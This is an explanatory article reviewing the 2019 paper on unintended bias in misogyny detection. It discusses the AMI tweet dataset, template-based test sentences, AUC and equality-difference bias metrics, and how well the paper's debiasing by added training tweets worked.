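# Unintended bias in misogyny detection: the 2019 paper by Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini

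## The error the paper studied and where it comes from

*Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (2019), by Debora Nozza, Claudia Volpetti and Elisabetta Fersini, is a seven-page paper about software for detecting hatred of women in online text. It appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE/WIC/ACM International Conference on Web Intelligence, held in Thessaloniki in October 2019. Nozza and Volpetti are equal first authors. Nozza and Fersini were at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and Volpetti at the Politecnico di Milano.

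Nozza and colleagues argue that because misogynous messages often contain words like "women", a program that learns from examples of misogyny may come to treat the word itself as a sign of it. It will then give a high misogyny score to a harmless sentence such as "You are a woman". The researchers set out to measure this error with artificial test sentences and to reduce it with extra training data. They tried both on their own classifier, which labelled about 72% of the test tweets correctly, some two percentage points better than the previous best.

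### From a text to a decision

A misogyny classifier gives a text a score, here between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more the text resembles the misogynous examples the classifier learned from. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Nozza and colleagues used 0.5 when they counted errors, so a text that scored 0.6 would count as misogynous.

The classifier can flag a harmless text, which is a false positive, or miss a misogynous one, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

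Changing the threshold cannot fix a wrong ordering, though. Suppose "You are a woman" scores 0.7 and a real threat scores 0.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the threat will also flag the harmless sentence. Some users also never set a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) points out that people can also use the scores to rank texts, for instance so that moderators read the worst ones first.

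People label a few thousand texts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's scoring rule until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Any pattern in the texts that helps predict the labels can end up in the rule, including patterns unrelated to hostility.

### The tweets behind the classifier

The labelled texts came from Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), a shared task, or contest in which research teams build systems for the same problem on the same data. AMI ran in 2018 at Evalita, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, and had one set of tweets in Italian and one in English. Nozza and Fersini helped to organise it and wrote the official description, *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (2018), with Paolo Rosso. Two of the bias paper's three authors were therefore looking for a fault in classifiers trained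 on data they had helped to make.

The English set has 4,000 tweets for training, of which 1,785 (45%) are misogynous, and 1,000 for testing, of which 460 (46%) are. According to Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, six experts labelled the tweets, using the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) as an internal tool. Nozza and colleagues write less exactly that human annotators labelled them through the platform, which could suggest anonymous crowd workers. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynous, where 1 is perfect, and 0.45 on which kind of misogyny it was. The bias paper uses only the yes-or-no label, so sloppy labelling does not look like the main source of the error.

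The error more likely comes from how the organisers found the tweets. They downloaded tweets that contained chosen keywords, and the English examples they give are all slurs. They monitored the accounts of likely victims, such as public feminists and the targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. They also downloaded the past tweets of users who openly declared a hatred of women in their profiles. They then used keywords again to select about 10,000 of these tweets for each language.

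This approach is practical because a random sample of Twitter would contain very little misogyny, and six people can read only a limited number of tweets. However, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared popular datasets of abusive text and found the most noticeable biases in those whose makers had searched for abuse instead of sampling at random. The scores earlier researchers had reported on such data dropped a good deal under more realistic conditions.

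### How a word turns into evidence

In the AMI training data, 727 of the 1,785 misogynous tweets (41%) are aimed at women in general rather than at one person. One of the organisers' examples reads "Women: just an inferior breed!!!" Such tweets are hard to write without some word for women.

The non-misogynous tweets came through the same keyword filters. One of the organisers' examples uses a slur for women against the footballer Giorgio Chiellini, which is rude but does not count as misogyny under the rules of the task. A classifier can learn from such tweets that a slur alone does not make a tweet misogynous. To learn that the word "women" is not itself a sign of misogyny, it needs ordinary tweets from people who mention their wives or write about women's football, and these are probably scarce in data collected this way.

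Borkan and colleagues note that, without intervention, machine learning systems often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels" during training. Detecting the word "women" is much easier than working out from a whole sentence whether it expresses contempt or merely mentions women. If the word alone predicts the label often enough in the training tweets, there is little pressure on the classifier to learn the difference.

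The clearest numbers for this come from research on toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that their classifier gave high toxicity scores to statements like "I am a gay man". In their training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that flagged every comment with the word would have been right more often than wrong.

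Single words can lean heavily towards one class even though the AMI data as a whole is nearly balanced between misogynous and harmless tweets. Nozza and colleagues calculate how each of their words for women splits between the two classes as a step in their debiasing, but they do not publish the figures. Their explanation of the error is therefore plausible but undocumented in the paper.

Godoy and Tommasel (2021) later looked for the effect in the same tweets in *Is My Model Biased?*. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it texts consisting of a single word. It assigned a 0.92 probability of misogyny to "female" and 0.91 to "lady" (both words had been cut down to their stems). "Women" was among the five words with the most influence on the classifier's output. They also trained other standard classifiers, and the five types flagged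 between 27% and 68% of harmless test tweets as misogynous. Those rates include errors from every cause, not just words for women, so the single-word scores are much more direct evidence of the effect.

Godoy and Tommasel also listed the five words most skewed towards the misogynous class in the training tweets, and the five to which the classifier reacted most strongly on their own. Only one word, a slur, was on both lists. They conclude that a skewed word does not necessarily produce a biased classifier, and that bias around a word does not necessarily mean the word was skewed in the training data. When they removed "women", the classifier ranked the test tweets somewhat better overall but did worse among the tweets that contained the word, so the word was not pure noise. Skewed data explains how the error can arise, but finding out which terms are affected requires testing the trained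 classifier as well as counting words.

The ordinary test tweets are poorly suited to measuring this bias because the organisers collected them in much the same way as the training tweets. A classifier that relies on the word "women" can still score well on them, so Nozza and colleagues, like others before them, wrote artificial sentences in which every term appears in the same contexts.

### What "unintended bias" means

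Nozza and colleagues take their definition of unintended bias from Dixon and colleagues, who observe that every classifier is biased on purpose. A toxicity classifier, for example, is meant to score toxic comments higher than others. Its makers did not intend the scores to depend on which group a comment mentions.

Dixon and colleagues say a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing certain identity terms than on comments containing others. An identity term is a word that names a group of people or its members. Their definition starts from a broader one, in which a biased model performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They have no information about who wrote or read the comments, so they narrow the definition to comments *about* different groups. Deciding what a comment is about is also difficult, so they narrow it again to the words in the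 comment. Dixon and colleagues chose 51 identity terms by hand, and Nozza and colleagues use twelve, all of them words for women, such as "women", "wife" and "she".

The definition excludes text about women that uses none of the twelve words, and any harm that depends on who is writing. Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in this sense from fairness, by which they mean the effect on people. They imagine a classifier that scores every comment with the word "gay" above the threshold. Its bias is the same wherever it is used, but its effect depends on what a website does with the scores. If the website deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who want to use the word. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish them, those comments might appear sooner than everyone else's. If the moderators publish in batches, the bias may make no difference to anyone.

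The definition has a more awkward omission for misogyny detection, because it compares identity terms with one another. That works well for Dixon and colleagues, whose list includes both "gay" and "straight", and both "female" and "male". But a classifier could flag harmless sentences equally often whether they contain "women", "wife" or "she", and never flag a harmless sentence about men. Measured on twelve words for women, it would have no unintended bias, even though it makes the mistake that Nozza and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

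One way to detect this error is to change only the identity term in a sentence and compare the predictions. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a prediction would change if the text referred to a different group. In their example, toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

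### Was it the first attempt?

Nozza and colleagues call their work the first attempt to measure and reduce unintended bias in misogyny detection. Most of their method closely follows earlier work by Dixon and colleagues, as they acknowledge. Dixon and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested it on sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates. They then added 4,620 harmless texts containing the worst-affected terms to the training data, which reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen texts did not reduce the differences at all, so the improvement came from which texts they added.

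The closer forerunner is *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, by Park, Shin and Fung (2018). It opens with the example "You are a good woman", which a classifier had labelled sexist. To measure the problem, the researchers generated 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a term was male or female, and tested three types of neural network on them. They trained one set of networks on about 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism, which the dataset's creators had found by searching for terms such as "feminazi", and the other on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general.

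The networks trained on sexist tweets had false positive rates for male and female sentences that differed by 14 to 37 percentage points, depending on the network and how it represented words. The gap stayed below 5 points for the networks trained on general abuse. Park and colleagues report that the bias was towards the female terms in every experiment. They reduced the gap most, by 89%, when they swapped male and female words in the training data and used word representations from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. Accuracy on ordinary tweets fell slightly as a result.

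This comes very close to what Nozza and colleagues did a year later. The remaining difference depends on whether sexism and misogyny are different things to detect, which the field has not settled. *Divided by discipline?*, a literature review by Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), found that some researchers treat the two as the same, others treat misogyny as a subset or a more intense form of sexism, and computational studies often use the words interchangeably. Nozza and colleagues cite Park and colleagues for work on gender bias in abusive language, but do not mention that some of Park and colleagues' classifiers had been trained to find sexism.

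The claim to be first is narrow but has some substance, since it holds for misogyny detection as a task of its own, with its own data and labels. Park and colleagues label an insult to a man as a positive case in their test sentences, which makes sense for general abuse detection but not for a classifier meant to find only hostility to women. Nozza and colleagues wrote sentences whose labels fit their task, but they dropped the male terms and so lost the most direct way to check whether "You are a woman" scores higher than "You are a man".

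## How the test set is built and what its metrics can show

Nozza and colleagues chose their identity terms by looking up synonyms of "woman" in an online thesaurus and adding the plurals. They then dropped words, such as "gentlewoman", that appear fewer than three times in the AMI tweets. A classifier can learn almost nothing about such a word from the tweets, so an odd score for it might come from the ready-made sentence encoder the classifier uses. They left that complication to future work.

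The final list has twelve words: "woman", "women", "daughter", "girl", "girls", "mother", "she", "wife", "lady", "ladies", "girlfriend" and "sister". Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) print them in an appendix to *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, which reuses the test set. The list has no slurs, and it also lacks "female", to which Godoy and Tommasel's random forest gave a 0.92 probability of misogyny.

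### Twelve words in 122 templates

Each test sentence is a template with one of the twelve words in the gap. The 2019 paper prints six templates as examples, and they follow three patterns:

| Pattern | Non-misogynous | Misogynous |
|---|---|---|
| term + "should be" + verb | ___ should be protected | ___ should be killed |
| verb + term | appreciate ___ | hit ___ |
| adjective + term | amazing ___ | filthy ___ |

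Other templates use other verbs and adjectives, such as "love" and "awesome" for harmless sentences and "hate" and "inferior" for misogynous ones. The label depends only on the verb or adjective, so a classifier that ignored the identity term and knew which verbs and adjectives were hostile would label every sentence correctly.

The complete test set has 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous. Nozza and colleagues published it online with each sentence labelled 0 or 1. Each of the 12 terms appears in the same contexts, so each has 122 sentences, 61 harmless and 61 misogynous. Wrongly flagging one harmless sentence raises a term's false positive rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

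The 1,000 ordinary test tweets cannot isolate the effect of a single term, even though many of them mention women. Some terms appear mostly in misogynous tweets and others mostly in harmless ones, and the words around them differ too. If a classifier made more mistakes on tweets with "wife" than on tweets with "sister", the word "wife" might be responsible, but people might also make more sarcastic jokes about wives, and sarcasm is hard to classify. The templates avoid this problem by keeping the words around "wife" and "sister" the same.

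### Counting errors at a threshold

The simplest way to compare terms is to count errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of misogynous sentences that it misses. Dixon and colleagues calculate both rates for the whole synthetic set and for each term *t*, and add up the differences:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_t |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t|$$

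$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_t |\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_t|$$

Zero means that the classifier makes this kind of error equally often for every term, even if it makes many errors. A classifier that flagged every sentence in the set would have a false positive rate of 100% for all twelve terms, and both equality differences would be zero. Because the formula is a sum, the result also tends to grow with the number of terms, so figures from test sets with different lists of terms are not comparable.

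Both measures depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues picked a separate one for each classifier, at the point where its false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. Nozza and colleagues used 0.5 for all of theirs. This is simpler, but it makes classifiers harder to compare when one gives consistently lower scores than another. Fewer of its harmless sentences reach 0.5, and false positive rates close to zero cannot differ much from each other. Its false positive equality difference can therefore be smaller even if both classifiers rank the sentences in the same order.

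### Comparing scores without a threshold

AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids the choice of threshold. Take a set of harmless sentences *H* and a set of misogynous sentences *M*, and draw one at random from each. AUC is the probability that the misogynous one has the higher score *s*:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(H, M) = P\big(s(h) < s(m)\big)$$

A value of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

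Borkan and colleagues, in their paper on nuanced metrics, get three different measures out of this by changing which sentences go into *H* and *M*. For each term, they split the test set into the subgroup, meaning the sentences with the term, and the background, meaning the rest:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC}_t = \mathrm{AUC}(H_t, M_t)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC}_t = \mathrm{AUC}(H_t, M_{\text{rest}})$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC}_t = \mathrm{AUC}(H_{\text{rest}}, M_t)$$

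Subgroup AUC is low when the classifier cannot separate harmless from misogynous sentences that contain the same term. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means misogynous) is low when harmless sentences with the term score higher than misogynous sentences without it, which will produce false positives at many thresholds. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is low when misogynous sentences with the term score lower than harmless sentences without it, so the classifier is likely to miss them.

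A term can also push scores up a little without putting any pair in the wrong order. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compare sentences that have the same label. The positive average equality gap compares misogynous sentences with the term to misogynous sentences without it:

$$\text{Positive gap}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} - P\big(s(m_{\text{rest}}) > s(m_t)\big)$$

The negative gap is the same calculation for harmless sentences. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means that sentences with the term tend to score higher. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, a small upward shift in scores left all three AUCs at 0.99 or 1 but produced gaps of 0.42.

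A gap of zero means that when each sentence with the term is compared with each background sentence, the two groups have the higher score equally often. Borkan and colleagues write that it means the groups have identical mean scores, and Nozza and colleagues repeat this, but it is not quite right because the means can differ. If the sentences with the term score 0.1 and 0.9 and the only background sentence scores 0.2, the gap is zero although the means are 0.5 and 0.2.

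These metrics give five numbers for each of twelve terms. To get a single figure, Nozza and colleagues use the weighted bias score, the scoring rule of a public competition on toxicity classification. The rule gives equal weight to the overall AUC and to an average *G* of each of the three AUC metrics over the terms:

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\mathrm{AUC} + G(\text{Subgroup}) + G(\text{BPSN}) + G(\text{BNSP})\big]$$

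$$G(x) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_t x_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, *G* is the ordinary mean. The competition used *p* = −5, which pulls the average towards the worst terms. For scores of 0.9 and 0.5, *G* is 0.70 with *p* = 1 and 0.57 with *p* = −5. Nozza and colleagues report both versions.

### The metric they left out

Dixon and colleagues had proposed another measure, Pinned AUC. For "women", it is the AUC on a mixture of the sentences that contain "women" and an equally large sample of the whole test set. Nozza and colleagues rejected it because later work had found limitations in it and because the result depends heavily on how the sample is drawn.

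In the later paper, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues randomly deleted half of the non-toxic test sentences that contained "gay". The Pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the bias had shrunk, although they had not changed the classifier. This happens when terms differ in their share of toxic sentences. In the misogyny test set every term has the same share, and Borkan and colleagues say that Pinned AUC works well on such data.

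So the main published objection does not apply here. A better reason for leaving out Pinned AUC is that a low score could come from either over-flagging or under-flagging the term. The same paper shows that the metric is a weighted average of four AUCs, one of which falls when the classifier over-flags the term and another when it under-flags the term.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set had only two terms and two templates, and a classifier gave these scores:

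| | women | sister |
|---|---|---|
| appreciate ___ (harmless) | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| hit ___ (misogynous) | 0.80 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches both misogynous sentences but flags the harmless "appreciate women". The false positive rate is 1 for "women", 0 for "sister" and 0.5 overall, so the false positive equality difference is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The false negative equality difference is 0. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier passes both harmless sentences but misses "hit sister", so the false positive equality difference is 0 and the false negative equality difference is 1.

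The other metrics need no threshold:

| | women | sister | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| BNSP AUC | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Positive and negative gaps | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pinned AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Both subgroup AUCs are 1 because "hit" scores higher than "appreciate" for each word. The BPSN AUC for "women" is 0 because the harmless "appreciate women" (0.62) scores higher than "hit sister" (0.55). For "sister" it is 1 because "appreciate sister" (0.30) scores lower than "hit women" (0.80). The BNSP AUCs are reversed, with 1 for "women" and 0 for "sister". Pinned AUC, with both halves of the mixture weighted equally, is the same for "women", which the classifier over-flags, and "sister", which it under-flags.

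Only one pair of sentences is in the wrong order here, "appreciate women" and "hit sister". This error lowers the BPSN AUC of "women" and the BNSP AUC of "sister". It can be described as a score that is too high for "women" or too low for "sister", and the ordering alone doesn't determine which description is right.

### Why the averages hide the direction of the error

The two averages of 0.5 match because the BPSN and BNSP AUCs, each averaged over all twelve terms, are equal for any classifier. For any two different terms *t* and *u*, let *A*(*t*, *u*) be the share of correctly ordered pairs when the harmless sentence contains *t* and the misogynous one contains *u*. Every term has 61 sentences of each kind, so the BPSN AUC of *t* is the unweighted average of *A*(*t*, *u*) over the eleven other terms, and the BNSP AUC of *t* is the average of *A*(*u*, *t*) over the same terms. Averaging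 either metric over all twelve terms therefore means averaging the same 12 × 11 = 132 numbers.

Attanasio and colleagues report these averages for several classifiers. The BPSN and BNSP averages are identical to two decimals in all seven rows for English misogyny, and in all four rows that have figures for an Italian test set of the same design. On the larger toxicity set by Dixon and colleagues, the two averages differ slightly for four of the five classifiers, probably because some templates in that set contain no identity term. Those templates belong to the background of every term but to no term's subgroup.

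On the misogyny set, the average BPSN AUC and the average BNSP AUC rise by the same amount, so a rise in the first is no evidence that a classifier has stopped over-flagging words for women in particular. Only the values for individual terms show whether it over-flags "women" or under-flags "sister". Averaging the average equality gaps over the terms is even less useful, because the result is always zero. Whenever one term's sentences score higher than another's, the two terms' gaps move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

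This also affects the weighted bias score. With the ordinary mean, half of the weight falls on what is really one number. The version with *p* = −5 has this problem to a lesser degree, because a few very low BPSN values can lower their average more than moderately low BNSP values lower theirs.

### No words for men

All twelve terms refer to women, and every sentence in the set contains one of them. If a classifier added 0.2 to the score of any text with a word for women, the order of the test sentences would not change, and neither would any AUC or gap. The false positive rates would probably rise, but if they rose equally for all twelve terms, the false positive equality difference would stay the same.

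The test set can show that a classifier performs worse on sentences containing "women" than on those containing "sister", but comparing words for women with words for men requires paired terms like those of Park and colleagues. The raw false positive rates hint at a difference, but a high rate for "appreciate women" is hard to interpret without the rate for "appreciate men".

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) put female, male and neutral terms, such as "sister", "brother" and "sibling", into the same templates to make 1,002 sentences for each group. They trained a neural network on about 16,000 tweets labelled for sexism and racism, after making the wording of some of the tweets gender-neutral. The BPSN AUC was 0.58 for the female sentences, 0.79 for the male ones and 0.81 for the neutral ones, so the network over-flagged harmless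 sentences about women. The BNSP AUC was 0.87 for the female sentences and 0.68 for both other groups. The subgroup AUCs, which use only each group's own sentences, were nearly the same, at 0.72 to 0.75. When they trained the network on a different collection of about 100,000 tweets, roughly a third of them abusive, the BPSN AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for all three groups.

A misogyny test would need male terms only in its harmless templates. Comparing "appreciate men" with "appreciate women" would be enough to check whether a classifier over-flags words for women as a group.

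### Are the templates a fair test?

People rarely tweet phrases like "amazing lady" or "filthy sister" as complete messages, so a low AUC on the templates may partly reflect how unlike tweets they are. Dixon and colleagues warn that a low AUC on the combined set can have many causes besides bias. In the Italian version of the test, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2020), in *AMI @ EVALITA2020*, found that systems misclassified about 48% of the sentences with two rare verbs that mean "beat up" and "torture". A classifier that does not recognise a verb can misclassify such sentences whichever identity term follows it.

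Low BPSN and BNSP AUCs are much harder to attribute to identity terms in the misogyny paper than in Borkan and colleagues' work on toxicity. When Borkan and colleagues tried their metrics on templates, the toxicity classifiers had subgroup AUCs of at least 0.98, which means they separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly within each group. A BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" therefore had to come from the term. The misogyny classifier had an overall AUC of only 0.63 on its templates, so its low values may instead reflect frequent failures to rank sentences like "hit women" above ones like "appreciate women".

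The wording of templates can also change the amount of bias measured. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 43 variants of five templates from the toxicity test set, with roughly the same meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". They kept the variants that won a majority vote from a small group of experts. They then tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained further on Wikipedia comments.

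With the new wording, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78 and the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. For templates of the form "Being [identity] is [adjective]", the false positive difference was larger than the false negative difference with the original wording, but smaller on average after rewording. Seshadri and colleagues found similar instability in a test of gender bias in sentiment analysis, where 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion, nine of them changing from a significant bias to none.

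The misogyny test set looks vulnerable to this. It has 122 templates by the count used here, but fewer by the count of Seshadri and colleagues, who treat a sentence pattern with a slot for adjectives as one template. The six published examples come from only three patterns. However, Seshadri and colleagues tested only one model for each task. Their results show that the size of a measured bias depends on the wording, but not that rewording the templates would reverse the ranking of two classifiers, although it could.

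Templates are useful because only the term varies. If a classifier scores "appreciate women" at 0.62 and "appreciate sister" at 0.30, the surrounding words cannot explain the difference. Similar control is hard to get with real text. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers mark which groups 450,000 real comments mentioned, and even then the comments about different groups differed in other ways. They also compared these comments with synthetic sentences. The real comments revealed more bias, but the terms with the worst results in the synthetic set matched the groups with the worst results in the real one. This offers some reassurance that templates can identify the right terms, even if they may understate the bias.

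The sentences in this test set vary in grammar as well as in the term. "Hit women" and "filthy girls" are grammatical, but putting "she" into the same templates gives "hit she" and "filthy she", and "wife should be protected" lacks an article. Some of the difference in results between "she" and "women" could therefore come from the broken grammar.

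## The debiasing method and what its results support

Nozza and colleagues tried their debiasing on their own classifier, USE_T. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a ready-made neural network from Google, turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and tweets with similar meanings get similar lists. A single layer of artificial neurons then turns the list into a misogyny score. By their account, they trained only this layer on the AMI tweets, so debiasing could change how the layer uses the encoder's numbers but not the numbers themselves.

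Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini trained USE_T ten times and averaged the results, because training results vary between runs. Its mean accuracy on the test tweets was 72%. *Hateminers* (2018), which describes the winning English system in the 2018 contest, reports an accuracy of 70.4%. The difference is about 16 tweets out of 1,000, and the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on that many tweets is about 14. This is weak evidence that USE_T was better than the best earlier system, but it was roughly as good, which is enough for an experiment on bias.

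### Choosing the extra tweets

The debiasing follows the method of Dixon and colleagues. For each identity term, Nozza and colleagues counted the training tweets that contain it and the share of those that are misogynous. In the training data as a whole, that share is 45%. For the most skewed terms, they added harmless tweets containing the term until its share matched the overall one. If a term appears in *N* tweets, *m* of them misogynous, the number of harmless tweets to add is

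$$n = \frac{m}{0.45} - N$$

Suppose "wife" appeared in 60 training tweets and 40 were misogynous. Adding 29 harmless tweets that contain the word would lower the misogynous share from 67% to 45%. The last step is to retrain the same classifier on the enlarged data. Nozza and colleagues do not report which terms they treated or how many tweets they added.

The new tweets came from Waseem and Hovy's collection in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), which has 3,383 tweets labelled as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Dixon and colleagues had used sentences from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless; when they checked 1,000, 99.5% were. Nozza and colleagues chose tweets instead so that the added text would resemble the training data.

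Waseem and Hovy's labels suit this purpose fairly well. Their agreement with an outside reviewer was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and most disagreements were about tweets that they called sexist and she did not. For example, they labelled a complaint about lemon tarts on the television show *My Kitchen Rules* as sexist. If they erred towards calling tweets sexist, the tweets they labelled as neither racist nor sexist should contain little misogyny. But they too had found their tweets by searching for terms such as "feminazi", "gamergate" and the hashtag of the cooking show, so the harmless tweets cover a narrow range of subjects. A classifier might learn from them that talk about female cooks is harmless, but learn much less about mentions of wives and daughters.

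Nozza and colleagues made a second version, Debiased_length, balancing each term separately within ranges of tweet length. Dixon and colleagues had found this especially important because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. If the added tweets were mostly short, a classifier could learn to treat short texts as harmless. This would greatly affect its results on the templates, since a template like "hit women" is shorter than almost any real tweet.

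Adding training data can change a classifier regardless of the words in that data. Nozza and colleagues therefore trained two control versions, Random and Random_length, with the same number of tweets drawn at random from Waseem and Hovy's collection. They do not say whether they drew only harmless tweets, although they later describe their strategies as "introducing only negative examples". They repeated each draw ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their plots show 100 trained classifiers for a debiased version and ten for USE_T, which suggests that they trained ten classifiers on each of the ten enlarged datasets.

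### The results

For the AUCs and the weighted bias scores, higher is better. For the equality differences, lower is better.

| | USE_T | Debiased | Random | Debiased_length | Random_length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on test tweets | 0.7170 | 0.7045 | 0.7127 | 0.7003 | 0.7140 |
| AUC on templates | 0.6339 | 0.6423 | 0.6396 | 0.6437 | 0.6376 |
| False positive equality difference | 17.49 | 9.61 | 11.44 | 8.80 | 12.18 |
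| False negative equality difference | 20.64 | 18.65 | 26.28 | 12.42 | 26.90 |
| Weighted bias score, *p* = −5 | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Weighted bias score, ordinary mean | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.652 | 0.644 |

Nozza and colleagues conclude that debiasing made the classifier less sensitive to identity terms and left it about as good on ordinary tweets. The AUCs support this only modestly. The two debiased versions gained 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points on the templates but lost more, 1.3 and 1.7 points, on the test tweets. With random tweets, the gains were smaller (0.6 and 0.4 points) and the losses much smaller (0.4 and 0.3 points). The tables have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are real.

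The test AUC of 0.717 is also oddly low for a classifier with 72% accuracy. If the scores in each class roughly follow a bell curve, the AUC should be about 0.8. Nozza and colleagues do not describe the calculation, but my guess is that they used the classifier's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. The AUC would then equal the average of the accuracy on misogynous tweets and the accuracy on harmless ones, which is close to 0.717. If this guess is right, the AUCs in the table also depend on the 0.5 threshold.

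The equality differences changed far more than the AUCs, but they have no stated unit and their size is puzzling. With twelve terms and rates between 0 and 1, the sum in the formula cannot exceed 6, yet one reported value is 17.49. If that is a sum of percentage points, the average term's false positive rate was only 1.5 points from the overall rate. This is a difference of less than one sentence out of the term's 61 harmless ones, so there was hardly any bias to remove. If 17.49 is instead an average per term, the typical difference was about 11 sentences.

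Dixon and colleagues' figures are too large in the same way. They report 74.13 for about 50 terms, when the maximum possible is about 25. They too trained each classifier ten times, so perhaps both teams added up the differences from ten runs. Comparing the five versions still makes sense if Nozza and colleagues used one scale for all of them, but the absolute size of the bias remains unclear.

### Why random tweets helped

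The false positive equality difference fell by 45% with the targeted tweets and by 35% with random ones, about three quarters as much. In the versions balanced by length, random tweets achieved about three fifths of the improvement. Nozza and colleagues use the comparison to show that the gains are "not due only to the addition of data". This is true of their averages, but random tweets, which were not chosen for their identity terms, achieved most of the gain in this measure.

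Adding random text did not help Dixon and colleagues, whose false positive difference rose slightly, from 74.13 to 77.72. The difference in thresholds may explain the contrast. Extra harmless examples lower scores, which alone can shrink the false positive difference when the threshold is fixed at 0.5. Dixon and colleagues used separate thresholds, which would have largely cancelled out the effect of lower scores. Another possible explanation is that the random tweets contained many words for women, given how Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets.

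The differences in false negative rates across terms are better evidence for choosing tweets by term. They rose by 27% and 30% with random tweets, but fell by 10% with targeted tweets and by 40% with targeted tweets balanced by length. A small difference does not mean few errors, however, and Nozza and colleagues show the error rates only in plots.

### More missed misogyny

Their descriptions of those plots contradict each other. In the results section, they write that false positive rates fell for every term, but that the debiased classifiers had higher false negative rates, which varied widely between runs. In the conclusion, they write that both kinds of error decreased significantly for each term. Volpetti repeats the conclusion's version in her doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis and Hate Speech Detection* (2019).

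The results section is more credible, because it discusses the plots directly and because one would expect this method to increase false negatives. If the researchers added 500 harmless tweets to the 4,000, the misogynous share of the training data would fall from 45% to 40%. If nothing else changed, a text that used to score 0.50 would now score about 0.45, and the classifier would miss every misogynous sentence that had scored just above the threshold.

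The added tweets also make words for women weaker evidence of misogyny, as intended. But if "women" adds less to the score of "appreciate women", it probably adds less to the score of "hit women" too. A classifier that caught "hit women" mainly because of the word "women" will now miss it. To avoid this, it would have to learn more about "hit", but harmless tweets about women contain few examples of violent language.

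Nozza and colleagues similarly explain that they had added only harmless examples, to deal with false positives. They then write that the classifier became less accurate on "negative examples", which must be a slip for "positive examples". They also argue that the level of the error rates is not essential to measuring bias, because bias depends on whether the rates are similar across terms. That follows from their definition, but a moderator who relies on the classifier would care about missed threats.

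### The bias scores and the individual terms

Nozza and colleagues write that the debiased classifiers score higher than the others on both versions of the weighted bias score. With *p* = −5, this is wrong for Debiased, which scores 0.593 against 0.594 for USE_T. The other debiased classifier, Debiased_length, scores only 0.001 higher than USE_T.

Measured by the ordinary mean, both debiased classifiers gained more than a point, but the score that emphasises the worst results hardly moved. An equal improvement across terms would have raised both scores by about the same amount, so the lowest values must have improved less than the rest. This is a problem for a method meant to make performance more equal across terms. Whether the debiasing worked therefore depends on the metric, and the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) found little consensus among researchers on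 which metrics to use.

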